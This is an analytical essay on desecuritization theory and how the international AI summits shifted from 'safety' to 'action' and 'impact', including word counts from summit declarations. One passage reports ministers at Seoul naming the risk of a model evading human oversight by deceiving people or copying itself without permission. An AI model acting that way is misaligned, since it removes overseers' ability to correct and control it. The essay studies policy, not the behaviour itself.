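# What happens to safety commitments when an issue is deliberately desecuritized

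## Background: the AI summits, their promises and the idea of desecuritization

In the study of international relations, desecuritization means taking an issue out of the language and emergency procedures of security and handling it through ordinary politics. The idea grew out of the Cold War, and scholars have since applied it to the environment, minority rights and other fields. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent candidate. Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four international summits on AI. At the first two, in Britain and South Korea, governments and companies made promises about the safety of the most capable AI models. The next two, in France and India, had other themes.

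The summit promises were not law, so no parliament had to repeal them when the theme changed. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments at the first summit resolved to work through "future international AI Safety Summits", but no later summit had that name. The texts don't show whether governments and companies went on doing what they had promised once the summits had turned to other subjects.

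### The four summits

The British government convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union, and New Zealand joined almost a year later. The signatories warned that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm and set an agenda of shared research and national policies. A smaller group, which did not include China, also discussed testing. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the session's chair recorded that leaders of ten countries, the EU and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had recognised the importance of bringing governments and AI developers together. The British government also told Parliament that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a planned "State of the Science" report on the capabilities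 and risks of the most advanced models.

South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with Britain as co-chair. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a declaration with an annexed statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement, and the list of those countries does not include China. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reprints all three texts.

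Companies made their own promises at Seoul, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a public database of AI policy documents, lists sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit. A safety framework sets out which severe risks a company tests for, at what thresholds, and what it does when a model reaches one. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records new signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened.

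France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. According to ThePrint, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed its closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed its closing declaration, which Fortune (2026) described as nonbinding.

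Published counts of the New Delhi signatories differ because endorsements kept arriving. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports 88 signatories on 21 February and 91 three days later. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries, made up of 90 countries (including the United Kingdom), the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

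| Official name | Place and date | Host | Size | Signatories | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | About 100 participants | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Bletchley Declaration |
| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | — | Declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministerial statement: 27 countries and the EU. Company commitments: 16 companies at first | Seoul Declaration and Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
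| AI Action Summit | Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | Over 1,000 participants | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| AI Impact Summit | New Delhi, February 2026 | India | 600,000 recorded participants | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |

The attendance figures in the table come from *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), which gives none for Seoul. The figures are not directly comparable because New Delhi was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

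In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo written a month before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) called the summits an improvised sequence that depended heavily on each host's ability to organize a complex event quickly. They nonetheless credited the regular schedule with results, because one summit could set a deadline for the next, as Seoul did for the company frameworks. They urged governments to create a small standing secretariat and keep the most advanced AI as the core subject, and they warned that the series might drift. The French organizers had already added tracks on topics such as the future of work, innovation and culture.

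### Securitization and its reversal

Desecuritization makes sense only in contrast to its opposite, securitization. Both terms come from the Copenhagen School, a group of security scholars around Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver (1995) treated security as an act of speech, like placing a bet, making a promise or naming a ship, rather than as a condition a country is in. A state representative who calls something a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. Wæver concluded that those in power can always try to securitize an issue to gain control over it.

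Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) defines securitization in four parts. A securitizing actor, typically a government, declares that something poses an immediate threat to survival. The thing to be protected, called the referent object, may be a state, a population or a way of life. An audience has to accept the claim. Its acceptance legitimizes emergency measures that people would otherwise reject, such as secrecy or the suspension of ordinary rights. Buzan and Wæver's later wording, quoted in Stritzel (2007), also describes securitization as a shared understanding within a political community, so a speech that persuades nobody is only an attempt at securitization.

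Of the four parts, the audience causes the most trouble in practice. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out in *‘Securitization’ revisited* that the theory's founders said little about who the audience is or how to tell whether it has agreed. Some researchers treat a change in policy as the sign of acceptance, although policies can change a little or a lot. There may also be several audiences. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to persuade the public but got Parliament's formal agreement, which was enough for him to act.

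A government can warn about an issue without securitizing it. In a risk-based framing, it presents the issue as a possible future harm that calls for precaution and management, without naming an enemy or an emergency. This framing leads to testing and monitoring more readily than to emergency powers. People have framed AI both as a risk to manage and as a security threat. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the EU and China, treats talk of existential and systemic AI risk as a securitizing move that mobilizes political attention, authority and resources.

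The standard definition of desecuritization comes from a 1998 book by Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, in which an issue leaves "emergency mode" and becomes a matter for ordinary political bargaining. Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, reads this definition alongside a distinction between three conditions. A securitized issue stands above the usual rules. A politicized issue is a matter of public policy, which people argue about and governments make decisions and spend money on. A non-politicized issue is one that the state does not deal with at all. Hansen suggests using the word desecuritization only for a move into the politicized condition, where the issue stays on the agenda. She also sorts actual cases into four forms, ranging from the resolution of a threat to the silencing of those who feel threatened.

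Denmark's handling of COVID-19 illustrates each part of securitization, because Danish law gives the security label a legal form. Under the Epidemic Act, the government can categorize a disease as a "critical threat to society" for up to six months at a time, but it must first consult a parliamentary committee, where a majority can block the order. The government is therefore the actor, public health and the functioning of society are what it protects, and the committee is an audience that can reject the label. The label permitted measures such as lockdowns, bans on gatherings, coronavirus passports and mandatory face masks.

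Denmark's classification of COVID-19 as a critical threat to society expired on 10 September 2021. The Danish Ministry of Health's *COVID-19 no longer categorised as a critical threat to society* (2021) explains that the government had decided two weeks earlier not to renew it, citing high vaccination and control of the epidemic. The bans and the passports ended with the classification. Contact tracing, restrictions on entry into the country and free municipal isolation facilities continued under a lesser category, "disease dangerous to public health". The minister, Magnus Heunicke, said that the special powers "must not be the new normal in society", and added that the government was prepared to act quickly again. That November, as infections rose, the government restored the classification. The return of a desecuritized issue to security language and procedures is called re-securitization.

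Few issues have a security label that a government can lift on a set date. Hansen notes that there is no speech act for desecuritization in general, because an official who announces that something is no longer a threat is still talking in terms of threats. An issue usually stops being treated as a security matter because people in authority begin to talk about it in other ways. An observer of the AI summits therefore has to look for this change in titles, agendas and declarations. Alanoca and Okolo trace the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact".

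### Voluntary commitments, frontier AI and safety institutes

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a government or company that no court or regulator can enforce as such. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) classifies the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement, the Seoul commitments and the Paris statement as "voluntary outcomes" of the summits. The companies at Seoul also described their own commitments as voluntary, and the governments at New Delhi called nearly every initiative they mentioned voluntary or "non-binding". A voluntary promise can still be specific enough for outsiders to check, such as a promise to publish a named kind of document before a named meeting. A promise to "strengthen cooperation" gives them very little to check.

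The governments at Bletchley and the companies at Seoul both defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The governments, but not the companies, also included some specialized systems whose capabilities could cause harm. Under both definitions, a model that counted as frontier AI in May 2024 stops counting once better ones have overtaken it, and a promise about frontier AI applies to new models as they appear.

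An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its current name. Britain launched what it called the world's first at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own in the same month. At Seoul the leaders commended such public institutions for research, testing and writing guidance, and said they aimed to link them in an international network. Unlike the other products of the summits, the institutes have staff and budgets. This makes it harder for a government to close one unnoticed than to drop a sentence from a declaration, though it can still change what the staff work on.

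### Four outcomes for a promise

When the political setting of a promise changes, the promise can persist unchanged, weaken, move to another forum or into law, or lapse because its makers stop acting on it and nobody else takes it over. These outcomes apply to individual promises rather than whole documents, since a company may honour one of the eight numbered paragraphs of the Seoul commitments and neglect another.

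Evidence that a promise persists has to date from after the change of theme and match the promise's original wording. For example, a company might still publish its framework and apply the thresholds in it, or an institute might still test new models and share its methods with partners abroad. A press release reaffirming a commitment would not be enough, because a signatory can issue one whether or not it is keeping that commitment.

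Evidence of weakening comes from comparing what a signatory first undertook with what it later undertakes or does. The signatory may have dropped a threshold, changed "will" to "may", or moved a test from before a model's release to after it. The Seoul companies reserved the right to change their approaches if they explained the changes publicly, so a revised framework is weaker only if it binds the company to less than before.

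Failing to fully meet a commitment is different from weakening it later. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, cites a civil society tracker that checked the sixteen original Seoul companies after the February 2025 deadline. According to the tracker, six had fully met the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short. An observer would need to check again at a later date to see whether any of them had since weakened what they had in place.

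A promise has moved when a text in another forum, or a law, puts the same duty on the same actors. The case is stronger if there is evidence that the later text drew on the promise. Velasco and colleagues, for instance, say that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which guides companies in complying with the EU's AI law, built on the summit commitments. A shared topic is much weaker evidence, because the G7, the OECD and the United Nations were all doing their own AI work during the summits. The force of a promise may change when it moves, since a duty that was voluntary at Seoul can become compulsory in a law.

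Lapse is the hardest outcome to demonstrate, because the evidence for it is mostly that something is missing. A missed deadline is some evidence, but a company may still publish late. Stronger evidence would be that a government has closed a body without creating a successor, that a meeting is no longer held, or that a company has withdrawn a framework without replacing it. Even then, the promise may have moved to another forum or into law, so somebody has to check other forums and the statute books before calling it lapsed.

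For any of the four, the order of events also matters, but it isn't enough to link the outcome to the change of framing. A company may weaken a promise under pressure from competitors, and a government may cut an institute's budget along with everyone else's, with little influence from a summit's theme. Making the link requires further evidence, such as a stated reason or the same pattern in an earlier issue that also lost its security label.

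## How an issue is taken out of the security frame

Wæver built the idea of desecuritization on one large case, the division of Europe between 1960 and 1990. The communist governments of Eastern Europe saw almost any contact between their societies and the West as potentially dangerous, and could declare it a security problem. Wæver concluded that people who wanted change had to pursue it without giving those governments an occasion to do so. Under the slogan "less security, more politics!", he argued for turning threats into challenges, a formula he took from the German political scientist Egbert Jahn. Challenges are problems that a government handles by ordinary political, economic or cultural means.

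Wæver distinguishes security, in which people see a threat and have some measure against it, from insecurity, in which they see a threat and have none. Desecuritization leads to a third condition, in which people don't think of the matter as a threat at all, so neither word applies. A government that removes a protective measure while people still fear the danger makes them insecure rather than desecuritizing the issue.

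In *Security* (1998), Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde extended the analysis of security beyond military affairs, treating it as a type of politics that can arise over many kinds of issue. They called the return to ordinary bargaining the better "long-range option". They also noted that a security issue can become institutionalized, so that nobody needs to keep repeating the argument for emergency measures. Hansen points out in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* that this makes the issue harder to desecuritize, because opponents no longer have a public claim to dispute.

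### Hansen's four forms

Hansen sorted the published case studies by two questions: whether the parties still see each other as enemies, and whether people can argue about the issue in public. She identified four forms of desecuritization. These are ideal types, so an actual case may combine several.

In change through stabilisation, the parties begin to discuss an issue in terms other than security while the larger conflict remains. The original example is détente, the easing of tension between the Cold War blocs. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, described his policy toward the East as stabilising the status quo in order to overcome it. Western governments tried to remove some of the threats that the Eastern regimes used as excuses for repression, and the two sides negotiated over human rights and over what counted as interference in domestic affairs. Its drawbacks are that it protects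 whoever is in power and that the calm depends on both sides continuing to accommodate each other. Hansen suggests that the issue of Hungarian minorities in neighbouring countries receded in the same way after the Cold War. Tension returned in early 2011, when Hungary granted citizenship to thousands of ethnic Hungarians abroad and Slovakia saw the move as nationalist.

Replacement means that one issue leaves the security agenda while another takes its place. Bülent Aras and Rabia Polat found this pattern in Turkey, which stopped treating its relations with Syria and Iran as security problems while northern Iraq was becoming one. Andreas Behnke argues that a replacement always comes. He relies on Carl Schmitt, the German legal theorist who thought that a political community cannot exist without an enemy. Hansen leaves open whether this is so, but she notes that the new threat need not be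 another country, since Wæver thought that Europe after the Cold War had come to see its own violent past as the threat.

Denmark and Germany fought over their border region in 1848–50 and again in 1864. After a referendum in 1920, both countries adopted policies for the minorities on their side of the border, which today is hardly a political issue. Hansen calls this form of desecuritization rearticulation, in which the parties find a political solution to the grievance behind the threat. She doesn't attribute the settlement to goodwill alone, since Germany had just lost a world war and may have seen the referendum as the least bad option. Gorbachev's 1987 Murmansk initiative on the Arctic is another of her examples. No rearticulation is final, because later politicians can reopen old grievances.

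Silencing removes an issue from security discussions by shutting out the people it concerns. Megan MacKenzie studied women who had fought in Sierra Leone's civil war. International agencies and their local partners later described them as abductees, camp followers, domestic workers and sex slaves rather than soldiers. The agencies saw male ex-combatants as a possible cause of renewed war, so the men received money and help in returning to civilian life, while the women missed out on this support. Hansen hesitates to call silencing desecuritization, because most things have never been security issues and the word would mean little if it covered them all. She still links this case to the theory because the women had been classed as combatants during the war before others excluded them from that category.

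### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

All four forms start from a securitized issue, so they leave out issues that officials have framed only as risks. Some scholars had argued that risk was the new security, because it let governments make exceptional measures permanent and use them against dangers that were only possible. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, instead distinguished risk from security. A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an invading army. A risk is a condition that makes harm possible, such as building houses on a flood plain. A government can defend itself against the army and may one day be rid of it, but it has to keep managing the flood plain for as long as people live there. Corry used climate change as his test case.

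Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) applied the distinction to AI in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. They examined 25 statements by American government bodies, scientific organizations and news outlets, using a three-way scheme adapted from work on climate policy by Mark Rhinard and colleagues. The last row of the table gives an example of each type from their material.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
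|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers describe the issue | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something that people can measure, adjust and govern |
| What they call for | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best trade-off with other goods |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precaution, including safety margins | Compromise |
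| American example on AI | Interim report of the National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | President Biden's executive order on AI, October 2023 | Speech by Secretary of State Antony Blinken, September 2024 |

The commission, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. Of the codes that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells assigned to its report, 10.67% concerned militarization and 3.34% regulation, compared with 1.60% and 20.32% for Biden's order. The scientific organizations mostly spoke of danger to humanity as a whole. The researchers classed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 as threat language because it put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, even though it contains the phrase "risk of extinction". The word "risk" is therefore not enough to identify which framing a speaker is using.

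These counts are limited because a defence-minded commission and a president instructing federal agencies would use different vocabularies in any case. The counts also record only what speakers said, not whether any audience accepted it.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see drawbacks in framing AI as either a threat or a risk. Threat language helps governments bypass normal decision-making and divert money from other priorities, while risk language can make insecurity feel permanent. They would move AI from threat to risk and, in the long run, into ordinary policymaking, which they think is possible for many measures. Biden's order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, and such duties are standard in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries, where they don't need a security justification. By contrast, a system in which a government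 registered, monitored and controlled every model above a certain capability would probably need securitization first.

If officials have only ever presented an issue as a risk, they haven't securitized it, so they cannot desecuritize it in the strict sense. They can still replace precaution with ordinary bargaining, which also raises the question of what happens to the measures they adopted earlier. Bourbeau and Vuori, in *Security, Resilience, and Desecuritization*, describe "pre-emptive desecuritization", in which an actor rebuts a security claim before it becomes policy. Their example is China's "peaceful rise", a slogan Chinese officials used to counter American talk of a China threat.

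### Deliberate act or fading away

Scholars disagree about whether anybody can desecuritize an issue on purpose. Behnke thinks that even an open debate about an issue's status keeps it tied to security, so the issue can only fade away. Jaap de Wilde, Faye Donnelly and Juha Vuori describe active moves, such as opposing a security claim outright, drawing attention to a competing threat or making a symbolic gesture. De Wilde also lists ways an issue can leave the agenda without anybody intending it, for instance when the problem is solved or the audience loses interest. Bourbeau and Vuori take the active view because case studies show politicians making such moves, though they grant that it is hard to say exactly when a desecuritization ends.

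Both sides can be right about different cases, and Wæver describes one of each. Détente was a policy, and the leaders who made it explained it in public. In 1989, the East European elites lost confidence in themselves, nobody called for order to be restored, and the appeal to security stopped working. Wæver counts this collapse as desecuritization too, although no government had chosen it.

A desecuritization can count as deliberate if a named actor with authority over the issue carried it out, stated its aim, and changed a document accordingly.

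The actor's authority depends on the setting. In *'Securitization' revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka report Mark Salter's distinction between popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, each with its own expectations. This suggests that ministers could take an issue off the security agenda of their meetings while scientists still treat it as a danger. An observer should therefore say which audience the actor could speak to with authority.

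Officials can state the aim of desecuritizing an issue without mentioning security, by saying what the issue should be about from now on. A minister who says that a meeting should now be about jobs has stated such an aim, but one who adds jobs to the agenda alongside catastrophic harm has only widened the discussion.

Requiring a changed document excludes cases in which only the tone has softened. Hansen describes politicians who stop calling immigrants a threat and speak of helping them in their own environments, while strict immigration controls stay in place. The document should therefore be one that directs somebody's work, such as a mandate, a budget, an agenda or a law. Searching for the word "safety" isn't enough, because its associations differ between countries. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang measured which terms were closest to "safety" in official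 AI texts from 2023 to 2025. The closest term was "health" in the EU's texts, "robustness" in the American texts and "stability" in the Chinese texts. The Chinese word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. Deleting the word may therefore mean giving up product standards in one country and a doctrine of public order in another.

Denmark's decision not to renew its COVID-19 classification meets all three conditions of the test. The collapse of 1989 fails because it had no stated aim. The test will, however, miss some deliberate cases. Hansen imagines that researchers find an affordable cure for HIV/AIDS and that officials then treat the disease as a purely technical matter, so that public debate doesn't endanger the funding or revive the old fears. These officials would be acting deliberately but would have good reason not to say so.

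### Whether ordinary politics is better

Wæver makes his fullest case for ordinary politics when discussing the environment. Environmental damage is mostly unintentional, he argues, whereas security thinking assumes an opponent with a will of its own. Security also suggests defence by a centralized state, which is often a poor way to deal with a global problem. It encourages people to look for the danger abroad and overlook their own contribution, and it defends the existing order whether or not that order deserves it. Wæver quotes Buzan's suggestion that making producers and consumers count environmental costs might do more good in the long run than giving states emergency powers. Wæver still accepts that some prospects are so worrying that responsible people should securitize an issue to prevent the worst.

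Jef Huysmans objected that Wæver's preference for desecuritization was managerial, since Wæver had recommended it as "more effective". Claudia Aradau also thought that the Copenhagen School paid too little attention to politics, and she faulted it for rejecting emancipation as a goal. In her work on sex trafficking, she wanted people to call the women workers instead of victims or migrants, both established terms in the security debate. On Hansen's reading, this change of word would open political space for the women.

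Rita Floyd objects that desecuritization is not necessarily morally better than securitization. MacKenzie's study of Sierra Leone supports her, because men there received help when they were labeled a security concern, and women missed out on help because they were not.

Hansen replies that security claims make sense only against a background of ordinary politics, so a decision to take an issue out of security is as political as a decision to put it there. She adds that the Danish word *effektiv* can also mean enabling, and that emancipation isn't the only basis for a moral argument. Her reply is a good answer to the charge that the theory has no politics in it, but a weaker answer to Floyd. Hansen concedes most of Floyd's point when she says that no universal principle favours desecuritization and that anyone who wants to present an issue as resolved must justify this on the merits of the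 case. Those merits would cover what people lose when the security label is removed, which may include promises.

### What each form implies for earlier promises

The theorists say little about promises that governments or companies made while an issue was framed as a security matter. Bourbeau and Vuori observe that scholars have neglected even the question of how an issue stays desecuritized. None of the theorists predicts what happens to such promises, so any prediction is an inference from Hansen's definitions.

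The inference starts from three things that sustain a promise made out of alarm. The danger gives a reason for it, an audience would object if the signatories broke it, and a meeting or office regularly checks whether they are keeping it. Each of the four forms of desecuritization affects these supports differently.

Under stabilisation, the danger remains in the background and the parties agree, openly or tacitly, to talk about other things. Invoking the old promise would bring back the language they are trying to avoid, and so would withdrawing it, because the signatory would have to explain why the danger no longer mattered. So the parties do neither, and the promise stays on paper, unused. This would look much like a lapse to an observer, but the text would still be there if the parties became alarmed again.

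Replacement, in which one security concern gives way to another, should redirect a safety promise toward the new concern. The audience is still afraid, but of something else, and the government can use the offices, staff and procedures that served the first concern for the second. This is cheaper than closing them and starting again. For example, a body that promised to test products for accidental harm might keep its laboratory and methods but begin testing for sabotage by a rival state. Its testing would continue, and might even grow, while the original promise weakened. Anyone who checked only whether the body still existed would miss the change.

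In rearticulation, the parties deal with the grievance itself, and the safety commitment loses its emergency justification. It then has to compete for money and attention like any ordinary policy. The parts that need exceptional powers are likely to be dropped, while the parts that resemble normal regulation can become routine rules with a budget and a responsible official. Denmark's COVID-19 measures divided in roughly this way when the classification expired. The commitment would then move into law or administration, possibly in a diluted form.

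Researchers differ on how well such routine rules last. Bourbeau and Vuori suggest that institutions can "lock in" a desecuritized understanding of an issue, because it is difficult for a society to change course once it has set out. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) gives reason for doubt. It argues that in climate policy, apocalyptic images rarely lead to exceptional measures, but they make everyday risk management possible and legitimate. If that holds more widely, a rule could become routine and still lose its legitimacy once people stopped speaking of catastrophe.

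Silencing an issue probably allows safety commitments to lapse, because the people who would complain about a broken promise have dropped out of the discussion. A signatory can then stop keeping its promise without consequences, and without announcing or documenting the change.

Silencing and stabilisation are hard to tell apart while an issue is not treated as a threat, because in both cases nobody mentions the commitment. When the issue is treated as a threat again, signatories should be able to return to the old commitment after stabilisation, because they never disowned it and the other parties still recognize it. After silencing, they would probably have to negotiate a new one with people who may not know the first existed.

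## How the AI summits changed their framing, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Each AI summit ended with a text in the name of the participating governments. Comparing these texts shows when the governments stopped writing about safety and how long they kept acknowledging the promises from Bletchley and Seoul.

### The words in the four texts

The table shows how often six words appear in the four main texts, per 1,000 words, with the number of occurrences in brackets. The texts are the UK government's Bletchley Declaration and *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) from Paris, and the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026). The counts include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", but not "safe", "secure" or "cybersecurity".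 They exclude titles, headings and lists of signatories.

| Word | Bletchley, 2023 (1,135 words) | Seoul, 2024 (682 words) | Paris, 2025 (793 words) | New Delhi, 2026 (891 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety | 10.6 (12) | 11.7 (8) | 5.0 (4) | 0 |
| risk | 15.9 (18) | 5.9 (4) | 1.3 (1) | 0 |
| catastrophic | 0.9 (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| security | 0.9 (1) | 0 | 0 | 2.2 (2) |
| innovation | 1.8 (2) | 4.4 (3) | 3.8 (3) | 3.4 (3) |
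| development | 4.4 (5) | 10.3 (7) | 8.8 (7) | 12.3 (11) |

The word "risk" declined before "safety" did. "Risk" was the most common of the six words in the Bletchley text, but its rate fell by almost two-thirds in the Seoul text, while "safety" became slightly more frequent. The governments at Bletchley warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but "catastrophic" does not appear in any of the three later texts.

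In texts this short, one extra word changes the rate by a point or more. The terms also vary in meaning. Three of the eight uses of "safety" at Seoul are parts of names, such as "AI Safety Summit". Two of the four at Paris refer to the earlier summits' work, so the fall after Seoul is steeper than the rates show. "Development" is the least reliable of the six terms. Only one of its eleven uses at New Delhi refers to economic and social development, while the others concern skills, research, AI systems or drafting the summit's own initiatives.

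The figures for Seoul also leave out the ministers' longer statement, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprints. The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement does not mention thresholds.

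The New Delhi declaration does not use the words "risk" or "safety", as Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) wrote after the summit, and it does not use "safe" either. Bologa slightly misquotes its passage on security, writing that the "potential security aspects" of AI remain important. The declaration says that "deepening our understanding" of those aspects remains important. The governments at Bletchley had called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent. The New Delhi drafters may or may not have been working from that sentence, but their version refers to security aspects instead of risks and calls understanding them important instead of urgent.

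The two words were already missing from the draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a working paper for member states dated 10 February, before the delegations arrived. The draft's paragraph on security is the same as the final one. The paper is marked "revised", so an earlier draft may have been different.

The Paris statement was the last summit text to acknowledge the companies' Seoul promises, and the last to use the word "risk". Its signatories noted the voluntary commitments and commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential". The verb "noted" is not evidence of a downgrade, because the leaders at Seoul had also said only that they "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were then new. A commentary from eTrade for all, an e-commerce partnership led by the UN's trade and development agency, calls "noted" a diplomatic term that falls just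 short of ignoring something. The New Delhi declaration refers to "industry-led voluntary measures" in general, but does not mention the earlier summits or what companies had promised at them.

### Seoul and the French preparations

South Korea and Britain left "safety" out of the second summit's name and made safety, innovation and inclusivity its three goals. The leaders' declaration referred to the next meeting as the "AI Action Summit", so France had chosen that name by May 2024, almost six months before Donald Trump won the American presidential election.

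French officials' doubts about the Bletchley approach went beyond the title. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, examined a report by a French government-appointed AI commission whose head was also in charge of organizing the summit. The commission largely dismissed the risks of frontier models as hype, and suggested that people were using those risks to justify barriers to entry that would protect the leading companies, most of them American. One example was an American order requiring providers of computing infrastructure to tell the US government when foreign customers trained powerful models. The commission saw this as a way to slow foreign developers, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American dominance.

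Pouget concluded that France had given frontier risks a lower priority, and that its vision appeared "at least in part" to be a response to the American and British securitization of AI. The French government's own material supports the first claim better than the second. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes a wish to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality". The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists three objectives: access to "independent, safe and reliable AI", AI that is better for the environment, and governance that is effective and inclusive. Safety appears in this list as a quality of the product, alongside reliability.

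Another explanation is money. In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, some 18 months after it had proposed extending the law to such models. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, published by Lawfare, connects this reversal with Mistral, a French AI company that raised 105 million euros in June 2023. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. Pouget had a similar worry and advised France to convince other countries that it was not simply protecting its own industry.

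The summit's programme put these views into practice. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), a commentary for a British defence think tank, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet describe banners in the main hall reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The companies at Seoul had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the programme included no session for reporting on them. According to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), organizations hastily arranged their own presentations of the frameworks in hotels around the city, and the new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. All three writers support the Bletchley agenda, so their critical tone is unsurprising, but the programme is a matter of record.

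### Vance's speech and the two refusals

US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Vance 2025, *Remarks*). *The Spectator* headed its transcript with his best-known line, "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

Vance also said that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyse a promising technology. When a dominant company asks for safety regulation, he said, a government should ask whom the regulation would benefit. The French commission had raised the same suspicion about American companies. Vance said that safety concerns would not disappear altogether, but that the focus now had to be on opportunity. The full speech is in *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), which the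 GitHub user lmmx posted with corrected grammar.

He still used the language of security. He accused foreign adversaries of using AI for censorship, surveillance and propaganda, and promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. He warned other governments that buying cheap technology from authoritarian regimes would let those regimes into their information infrastructure.

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement, for what the Law Gazette called "apparently contrary reasons". The US gave no reason. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions a report in *The Times* that American officials had insisted on a text without references to existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. If this is true, the French met only the first condition, because the final statement includes a passage on AI and the environment and several references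 to the UN. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that many people attributed the US refusal to the statement's wording on diversity and inclusion.

In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the text but did not sign because it found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security. Britain signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, and Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what in the statement the government disagreed with.

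In a July 2025 letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the government's reasons almost word for word. She called Britain one of the world's leaders in "AI security" and did not use the word "safety". By then the government had replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI institute.

Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye were at Bletchley but are also missing from the list of Paris signatories that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published. Their absence may have had nothing to do with the wording.

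### The G7 statement and India's agenda

A few months after Paris, the G7 leaders met in Alberta and issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity, which Kraus found does not contain the word "safety". The leaders promised to promote prosperity, meet AI's energy needs and help small businesses adopt the technology. Their main worries were the strain on power grids and the "risks of disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution", so "risk" partly meant the danger of having too little AI. In 2023 the same group had started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct with guidance on testing models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves.

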